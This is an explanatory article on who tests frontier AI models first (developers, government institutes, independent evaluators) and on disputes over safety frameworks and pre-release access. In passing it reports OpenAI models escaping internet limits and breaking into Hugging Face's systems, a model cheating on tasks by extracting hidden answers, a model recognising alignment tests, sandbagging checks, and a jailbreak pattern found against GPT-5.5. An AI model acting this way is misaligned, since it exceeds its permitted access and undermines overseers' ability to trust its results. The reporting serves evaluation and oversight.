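# Who tests frontier AI models first, and how the first findings shape later accounts

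## How a new model comes to be tested

A frontier AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Its developer tests it before release, and sometimes a government institute or an outside research group does too. After release, anyone with an account can try it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines AI evaluation as the empirical assessment of models and systems to establish their safety properties, capabilities and risks. Methods range from automatically marked question sets to manual probing by domain experts.

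The UK government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), took the position in 2024 that no test of this kind can yet certify a model as safe. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes an evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, taken while the science of evaluation is still new. For a while, the earliest evaluations of a model are the only ones available, and people disagree about who should conduct them.

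### From checkpoint to public use

Training adjusts a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determines its output. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and its staff test some of them. Outsiders learn only what the developer later chooses to report about this stage.

The tested checkpoint may differ from the model that customers get. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures how well AI systems work on their own, kept a log of its work on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second checkpoint was final, and on 12 November that a bug might have affected it and that METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. METR's main results come from runs after the bug notice.

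Developers often use a new model internally before releasing it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that they increasingly use their most capable models to automate parts of their own research, and treats this internal use as a risk in its own right. Its main example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models, during internal testing, got around limits on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside testers have mostly come in later. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently they usually tested the final checkpoint shortly before public release, too late to catch a problem that arises earlier in development.

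Outside testers normally reach a new model through an API, which lets their software send prompts to the model and receive its output. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that this access rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch. Some testers run their own tests, some review the developer's methods, and others try the model on problems from their own profession and rate how much it helps. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a methods review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI had retrained the model to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outside groups had the resources to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise it and changed the procedure in response.

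When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card reporting its tests of the model. OpenAI's cards include summaries of outside evaluations, and the evaluators may publish their own longer reports once OpenAI has reviewed and approved them.

Testing continues after that, with far more people involved. *FLARE-AI* (2026) credits evaluators outside the developer's circle with wider expertise and a quick response to new problems. AISI also gives several technical reasons to test a model again after release: the developer may connect it to web search or let customers retrain it for special purposes, and outside programmers may build software that draws new abilities out of it. A model's ranking can also change. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it ranked first among the 136 models that the research organisation Epoch AI tracked. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page has since placed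 it in a tie for 71st of 242.

### Capabilities, safeguards and tendencies

A capability test measures whether a model can do something at all when a competent person sets it up to succeed. One example is METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. METR collects software tasks and estimates, mostly from paid human contractors, how long each takes a skilled person. An AI system then attempts all of them. METR fits a curve that relates the system's success rate to the human time, and the time horizon is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, or 26 minutes at a success rate of 80 per cent.

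Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that limit what a model will do for users, and a safeguard test measures how well they withstand attempts to get past them. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a single attack pattern that got the model to give forbidden answers to every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes the case and recommends that testers state clearly whether a result concerns capabilities or safeguards. Testing one can interfere with testing the other. For example, if a model refuses to explain how to grow a virus, the tester learns about its refusals but not how much virology it knows. OpenAI therefore gave the outside groups that tested GPT-5 for biological and cyber risks versions both with and without safety measures.

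Testers also examine what the model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. They look for deception, cheating on tasks, and sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. To check for sandbagging, Apollo Research, a non-profit-style evaluator known for its work on deception, told GPT-5.5 in effect that high scores might lead its developer to remove knowledge from it or block its release.

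The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning traces (the intermediate steps it writes out before an answer) complicate that result. In 52 per cent of the samples, they showed signs that the model had recognised a test of its alignment, against none in the comparison runs. OpenAI's playbook leaves open how outsiders should test for tendencies.

### Why one model gets several scores

Elicitation is the effort a tester puts into prompts, tools and computing budget to bring out what a model can do. Much of it goes into the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after a mistake. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes with its own harness and less than an hour with Codex, OpenAI's harness for its coding products, although METR could not run both on exactly the same tasks. Six months later, OpenAI asked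 evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex. METR's results suggest that such a test would have understated what GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could do.

A model's score also depends on its budget of tokens, the small chunks of text it reads and writes. In an AISI test of hacking ability, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI concludes that testers should report such a score as performance under a given harness and budget, not as the most the model can do.

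Even after the runs have finished, the score can depend on how the tester counts. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
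|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given; beyond the reliable range |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

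### Who does the testing

The developer can see everything, including the weights, training data, internal logs, earlier checkpoints and incident records. It also decides who else gets access and in what form, as Adan and colleagues note. Government evaluators, such as AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, which became CAISSI in autumn 2026), see what the developer agrees to share and can combine it with secret intelligence. CAISI often receives models with reduced safeguards or none. Independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, have usually had API access to a checkpoint, sometimes with its reasoning traces. The public sees the released product with its safeguards on, unless the developer has published the weights.

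Authors define "third party" differently. OpenAI uses it for organisations that sign its confidentiality agreements and may accept payment from it. *FLARE-AI* calls an evaluator under contract to the developer a second party and uses "third party" only for an evaluator with no such tie.

Outside testing before release is only a few years old. OpenAI dates its support for independent tests of early checkpoints to the launch of GPT-4, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a report on GPT-4 and Claude from 17 March 2023 as its earliest. These first tests were informal pilots. State institutes followed. AISI has built up its testing team since November 2023, and the American centre dates from the same year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By May 2026 the American centre had completed more than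 40 evaluations and had voluntary agreements with five large developers to receive models before release. The newest arrangement is the embedded evaluator, who works inside a developer with access to its systems, documents and staff. Anthropic has given six METR researchers this access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that these agreements fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

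### Three senses of "first"

The first evaluator of a model can be whoever ran the earliest test, whoever published the earliest result, or whoever produced the first result to reach a wide audience. These can be three different parties. The developer almost always tests first because it has the model before anyone else. Who publishes first depends on contracts and release dates, and who is heard first depends largely on newsletters, journalists and social media. The term "first evaluation" should be limited to the earliest test whose result reaches people outside the team that ran it.

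METR tested GPT-5 before its release, but METR's own list dates its report to 7 August 2025, the same day Epoch AI gives for the release. The dates of the testing come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked, and which cites METR's report for them.

| Date in 2025 | Had tested | Had published | Had an audience |
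|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July: METR receives its first checkpoint | OpenAI | No formal report | No public audience |
| 1 August: METR shares preliminary results | OpenAI and METR | No formal report | METR, with OpenAI |
| 7 August: OpenAI releases the model | OpenAI, METR and other outside groups; customers begin | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI, through the launch |
| 8 August: the day after | The same, and a growing public | Reviewers as well | METR and the reviewers, through the press |

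Microsoft's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, also tested GPT-5 before its release, spending several weeks on successive checkpoints with more than 70 experts. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, as miclchen points out, so its team was hardly independent. OpenAI had meanwhile given the outside groups selected results from its own tests to show how much the model had improved. On the narrow definition, the first evaluation of GPT-5 was therefore probably OpenAI's, and its first audience was a few testers bound by confidentiality.

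The wider public heard about METR's work in a much shorter form. The daily newsletter TLDR AI, in its 8 August issue, *OpenAI GPT-5, Cursor CLI, Grok ads* (2025), marked METR's report as a 44-minute read and summarized its finding in one sentence, that GPT-5 lacked, by a large margin, the capabilities needed to pose catastrophic risk. The summary does not mention two points in METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), that the risk in question was specifically catastrophic loss of control and that OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions had increased METR's confidence in the result. The newsletter's next item was a hands-on review, which called GPT-5 a fine daily tool for most users and too cautious for autonomous coding.

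The story that an AI slowdown was inevitable soon got more attention than either earlier account. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* reported that this had become the popular narrative, and quoted the White House adviser David Sacks, who saw leading models "clustering around similar performance benchmarks". Transformer disagreed and pointed to METR's time-horizon graph. METR's progress report for that summer also said that, on recent data, the ability of AI systems to work on their own might have been growing even faster than the long-term trend.

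## The case for the developer testing first

Only the developer has access to a model throughout its training, so it can run tests when nobody else can. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, planned for such tests in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. The company would run a full round of tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold, or after six months of later improvements. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary from the time of the policy's release, quotes the company's reason for dropping an earlier three-month interval, which was that teams had been putting the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

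The developer can also test a version without safeguards. xAI did this when it checked Grok 4 for knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. According to the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the model answered 60 to 71 per cent of the questions correctly on a test of practical virology, depending on the product version. Human experts manage about 22 per cent. xAI then added filters to its products to block detailed help with biological and chemical weapons. An outside tester could have found the same ability, but only xAI could install the filters. Similarly, OpenAI changed how GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol refuse high-risk requests after finding that they resisted jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a refusal) less well than before, according to the company's explanation quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

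The developer can also search the training data for a test's questions. If the model was trained on them, a high score partly measures memory. In-house testing keeps the weights and the most dangerous results inside one company. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards, and a full account of how the model helped with a weapon could help someone else build one.

Some developers also believe that they are better at elicitation than outside evaluators. A participant in a 2024 online discussion recalled an employee of one large developer saying that outside evaluators were very slow and that the company was far better at the job. That account is hearsay, and the evidence is mixed. METR measured a much longer time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with its own harness than with OpenAI's. Anthropic wrote that it expected it had "substantially under-elicited" Claude 3's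 capabilities.

### The 2024 exchange over outside audits

The developers' case was stronger when few outsiders could do the testing. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that decisions about a new model depended on little more than the judgement of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. Its author wanted strong third-party auditing. An Anthropic employee replied that they knew of no third party able to perform such an audit, and that it felt like "a fabricated option" for now. The employee added that Anthropic had committed to seeking feedback from outside experts and was funding new evaluators.

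The employee cited *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, in which METR asked people not to think of it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude, because its work on them consisted of informal pilots and research collaborations under confidentiality agreements. The critic pointed out that METR had also written there that it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and that Anthropic could have supplied that access.

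A METR employee then wrote that METR had limited capacity and could not promise thorough evaluations at short notice for all the top developers. But the employee said that developers' willingness to share access and information was "a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise", especially for lighter work such as reviewing a draft policy or placing a METR employee inside a company to observe. The employee thought it would be "pretty misleading" to conclude that Anthropic would love more outside evaluation but could not find anyone useful.

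Both shortages were probably real, and each made the other worse, since evaluators without access cannot gain experience. The argument from scarcity is much weaker now. The American government's testing centre has completed dozens of evaluations, and the METR researchers now inside Anthropic have far more access than the observer the METR employee suggested would have had.

### From test result to release

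A company safety framework is a published set of rules for making decisions based on test results. Outsiders helped to invent the idea. The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes how its author worked with METR in 2023 to develop it and pitch it to companies.

The framework starts with a threshold, an ability that would call for stronger safeguards. A model would meet the weapons threshold in Anthropic's 2024 policy if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, compared with what they could achieve using online resources from 2023.

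A model would cross another threshold, for AI research, by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or by speeding up progress so much that two years' worth happened in one. Anthropic estimated that effective computing power had been growing by a factor of about 35 a year, the product of 4.2 from more computing, 2.8 from better algorithms and 3 from improvements after training. Two years of that growth is a factor of 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to roughly 1,000.

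A company can't measure such abilities directly, so it tests the model on tasks that stand in for them and leaves a margin for error. Some Anthropic staff called the threshold the red line. The yellow line was the test score at which they could no longer rule out that the model had reached the red line. The gap between the two has to be wide enough to allow for errors such as weak elicitation. When the critic raised the admission about Claude 3, an Anthropic employee answered that the model had been so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to bring it up to them.

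A margin can be smaller than it looks. Anthropic's original policy set one autonomy threshold at a 50 per cent success rate on a certain kind of task, and its yellow-line test used five tasks. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that five tasks can show little. If the tasks are drawn at random, a model that can do exactly half of all such tasks has an even chance of passing two or fewer of the five. Anthropic partly made up for this by counting one success in ten tries as a pass.

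If a model crosses a capability threshold, Anthropic applies stronger safeguards, which it groups into AI Safety Levels (ASL). The weapons threshold, for example, triggered the ASL-3 rules on how Anthropic releases a model and protects its weights from theft. Crossing a threshold therefore doesn't normally stop a release. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" thresholds for biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement, and released it with what it described as its strongest safeguards yet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

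### Claude Opus 4.6 in the "gray zone"

Anthropic had a harder judgment to make about Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026: whether the model had reached the next autonomy threshold, which would have required ASL-4 safeguards. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical analysis of the system card, reports that the model was nearing the ceiling of the tests Anthropic had designed to rule this out. On one task, where the threshold was a 100-fold speed-up, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental harness. Anthropic associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work.

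Anthropic said it was in a "gray zone" where it could no longer straightforwardly rule out that the model had reached the threshold. According to the same analysis, Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 people and on qualitative impressions, and it released the model under ASL-3. It also wrote a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 dates that report to 10 February, a few days after the card.

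The survey deserves some weight because the staff had presumably used the model for real research, which no benchmark reproduces. But it covered only 16 people, all with ties to the company, and outsiders can't repeat it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3, but that its process was "breaking down" and was not on track to get the answer right reliably for Opus 5.

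Anthropic replaced the policy before the end of the month. Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 as a way to reinforce what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new version requires risk reports explaining why the company is going ahead with a model. The reasons will sometimes include a marginal risk assessment, an estimate of how much the model adds to existing risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must then approve each report. Outside review is compulsory only in special cases, but in April Anthropic gave the trust the power to request one.

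Anthropic assessed Opus 5, released in July, partly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 argues that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties. This is a sensible way to save work, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

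### Late, thin and missing safety documents

Outsiders can check this kind of reasoning only if the developer publishes it, and in 2025 several developers published late or hardly at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a model card, Google's term for a system card. Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google published a six-page card on 16 April. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, notes that Google first mentioned outside testers in a revision of 28 April and did not name them. A governance expert quoted by Fortune called the documentation "meager". Google published a longer report in late June.

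Google called the charge of a broken promise "inaccurate" and said that a detailed technical report would come with the final version of the model. On this view, the version people had been using since March was a preview. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reported that 60 UK lawmakers had signed a letter asking Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that AISI and other outsiders tested its models, including Gemini 2.5. Google did not give a date for AISI's test in that reply, but it told *Time* magazine that it had shared the model with AISI only after the March release.

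The gap was longer for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 without a card, as Willison (2025) noted at the time. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked xAI whether a card existed and got no answer. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's rival Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless".

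The card with the virology scores is dated 20 August, about six weeks after the release. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* adds that xAI apparently did not put instructions against misuse into the model's system prompt, the standing text that guides its answers, until late August. xAI was best placed to find and fix the problem, but the public seems to have had the model for weeks before at least one of the fixes.

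Other companies also published little. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first one. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. The argument is reasonable, but it lets OpenAI decide which of its models need a report.

The largest American developers published much more in 2026. Google produced a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz welcomed the length but often could not tell what the scores meant. He also complained that Google had changed the comparison model from one measure to the next so that Argon always won. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control and several dangerous capabilities.

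Comparing companies is still hard for readers. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect 'em all?* that developers often test different things, and that even on the same benchmark they may use different versions, tools or settings. A system card is therefore better evidence of how one model performs under the tests and settings its developer chose than of which developer's model is safer.

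Chinese developers still rarely publish safety test results. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* summarizes a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which looked at 857 models that nine companies had released since 2021. SemiAnalysis found specific safety results for 31 of the models, and only nine of those 31 had results by launch. The companies may have tested privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

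### Setting the threshold and judging the result

Even when a developer promptly publishes a detailed model card, a problem remains because the developer also chose the pass mark for its own test. For example, xAI tested Grok 4's honesty with MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that pressure a model to contradict its own beliefs. Under xAI's framework, a dishonesty rate below 50 per cent is acceptable. Grok 4's rate was 43 per cent, even with an instruction to be honest, and xAI concluded that the model presented a low overall risk.

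A company can also change its own standard. In May 2025, about a week before it announced ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft of the weights by employees with access to the systems that process them. Anthropic called the change minor. A critic replied that outsiders could not judge this because they did not know how many employees had such access.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on these practices. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, collected public evidence and survey answers up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded the companies. The overall score runs from 0 to 4.3 and also covers areas such as whistleblowing and harm already done.

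| Company | Published a safety framework | Grade for risk assessment | Grade for safety framework | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C+ | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | C- | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | No | F | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | F | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | D- | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | 0.47 |
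| Mistral | No | F | F | 0.33 |

The grades are informed opinion and depend on what companies disclose. The institute admits that it cannot verify the companies' claims and struggles to tell poor practice from poor transparency. Its indicators also reflect its own views. Companies gain credit, for example, for endorsing a call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

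The reviewers' specific findings are more useful than the letter grades. They found that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that Google DeepMind has no clear decision-making authority on frontier safety. No company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its own tests. In the Future of Life Institute's earlier survey, OpenAI answered that it has the final say on what its system cards include, even where they describe outsiders' work.

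The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came too close to a red line. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

The companies defend themselves mainly by pointing to competition. In 2024 Anthropic argued that if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic's own model would add little risk, and it might then lower its requirements. It promised that in that case it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* adds that such policies should be open to revision as "works in progress rather than sacred cows". More recently, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly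 warned that unreleased models were too dangerous to release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

The argument about rivals has some force, since a company that pauses alone does not stop the others. But one of the index's reviewers objected that if every developer makes its safeguards depend on its competitors, they will all race to the bottom. The condition also weakens the link between test results and decisions, because a company may find that its model has crossed a threshold and still relax the safeguards based on its own judgement of what its rivals are doing.

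## The case for governments testing first

A company that finds a dangerous ability in its own model has to weigh delaying the launch against losing sales and possibly falling behind rivals. A government has no model to launch, and it answers to the people who would suffer from a mistake. It can also use secret intelligence about who might misuse a model and what they would attack. If its testers find something alarming, they can warn the agencies that protect hospitals, banks and power grids before attackers can get the model.

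Secret knowledge matters most when testing a model's hacking ability. A developer's staff can check whether a model finds flaws in ordinary software, but they seldom know how foreign intelligence services get into military networks. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that American officials hope early access will reveal threats ranging from cyberattacks to military misuse. A government can also build tests around equipment that few AI companies own. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes Stormbreaker, which the department developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to evaluate language models and AI agents in power systems and other industrial equipment. If a government keeps its test questions secret, developers also can't train a model on them, even by accident.

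One argument for governments testing first is that it gives defenders more warning. Suppose a new model is unusually good at finding a kind of flaw that is common in old software. If the government learns this a month before release, rather than on release day, software makers can fix the flaws and hospitals can install the fixes before attackers get the model.

Governments already test other products. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives the example of the American road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. No American agency does all of that for AI models. The government tests the models developers agree to hand over, and it can't fail a model as it could fail a car.

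### From the 2024 agreements to an executive order

The American system began in 2024, under President Biden, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the centre that later became CAISI. Both companies also worked with AISI. CyberScoop reports that they gave government researchers access to their models, training data and classifiers (the filters that detect forbidden requests). The researchers studied how well the models resisted malicious hackers and stopped ordinary users from doing harm.

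In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) explains that these agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after public release and do related research. Microsoft signed a similar agreement with AISI.

White House officials were by then considering a larger role for the government. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them. Officials also had to decide which part of the government would be in charge. The commentator thezvi, in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, described the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, as fighting the intelligence agencies over this.

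President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had alarmed officials. He had postponed an earlier version because companies feared overregulation. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier outline gave the government 90 days with a model, while the signed order gives it up to 30.

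The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 covers the testing of new models, which works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber defence agency CISA develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
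2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets that description. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA and others.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get the model early.

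Trusted partners are organisations that receive a powerful model before the public does, usually so they can secure their own systems. Developers had already started early-access programmes for such partners on their own. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, reads the order as a response to these programmes and names OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber as an example.

The order's wording is looser than some of the press coverage suggested. The 30 days of government access end when trusted partners get the model, which may be weeks before the public does, though Washington Technology described them as "pre-public access". The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government three days would still be within the framework. The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at breaking into computers would not be covered.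 Section 3 also rules out reading the order as creating mandatory licensing or government clearance for new models.

Section 2 contains the plan for warning defenders. The Treasury is to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and help distribute the fixes, working with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that choose to take part. Other agencies are to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the order's two goals as faster innovation and better security, and notes that agencies must assess how models could help with defence as well as attack.

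Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported in early August that the White House had completed the framework on time. The White House did not publish the text.

### How voluntary the American system is

The administration restricted models from two companies while agencies were still designing the framework. In June it suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at first only for foreign nationals. Later that month it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its release.

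More than 30 people in industry and academia, including representatives of Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom, responded to the suspension of Fable 5 with a public letter. Defense One (2026) reports that they cited international competition and the need to patch weaknesses in networks. The second point is a serious problem for the argument about warning time, because defenders can use a model that finds flaws to fix them. A delay therefore helps defenders only if they have the model, or its findings, in the meantime. The order's trusted partners are only a partial answer, since the list may well include a large bank but probably not a small software company.

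The administration lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July, after weeks of negotiation. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that the companies' cooperation is voluntary. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* contrasted that statement with what had happened, and reported that the companies' lists of trusted partners would now need explicit government approval.

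Both descriptions are partly right. No law makes a developer submit a model, but a company that has watched the government cut off a competitor's customers has good reason to agree when asked. For supporters of government testing, the June restrictions show that a state can act on a danger even when the developer would rather go ahead. But the restrictions also give reason to doubt the government's judgment, because officials imposed them before the agencies had finished the procedure for deciding which models were dangerous enough.

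### British access and European powers

AISI also depends on developers' consent, but that consent has given it unusually extensive access. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, configurations that the public never saw, and internal security information. The researchers had also worked with early safeguards and classifier data while looking for ways around the protections.

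Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, if the developer's documents don't provide enough information to tell. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

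Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a developer that refuses, up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer for not doing so.

But the Act lets companies release a model before the AI Office has evaluated it, so the EU can force a company to let it test a model but has no right to test it first. AISI has often been among the first outsiders to test a model, even though it can't compel companies to cooperate. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026 only after months of talks. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

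### Washington and London

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved partners on 1 September 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that the company had not given the model to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) beforehand, although comparable American organisations had received it. This was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and Anthropic did not explain why. In its announcement, quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic said that the model was available only to some US organisations and that it was working with the American government to give more partners access, at home and abroad, "as quickly as possible".

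A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account appeared in Business Standard.

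The American official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at the start of the month, which is consistent with the official's account if American testers had finished with it first. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, mentioned the Astra test in a letter to a parliamentary committee, in which he acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's latest model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes him as saying that AISI's "trusted relationships" still let it test models that represented jumps in capability across the industry.

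On 22 September, two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) interprets the request as covering these models too. Once a model is on general sale, AISI can open an account like any other customer, but it then gets the model with its safeguards on and has lost the chance to test it before release.

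The American position has some logic. The companies are American, as are many of the networks that a leaked model would endanger, and the United States will want to make any repairs its own systems need before more people have the model. This is a reason to keep the number of testers small, but it doesn't show that American officials should test first. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. The NSA surely has large resources of its own, but the share it devotes to testing AI models is secret. If both countries tested at the same time, defenders in both would get the same warning.

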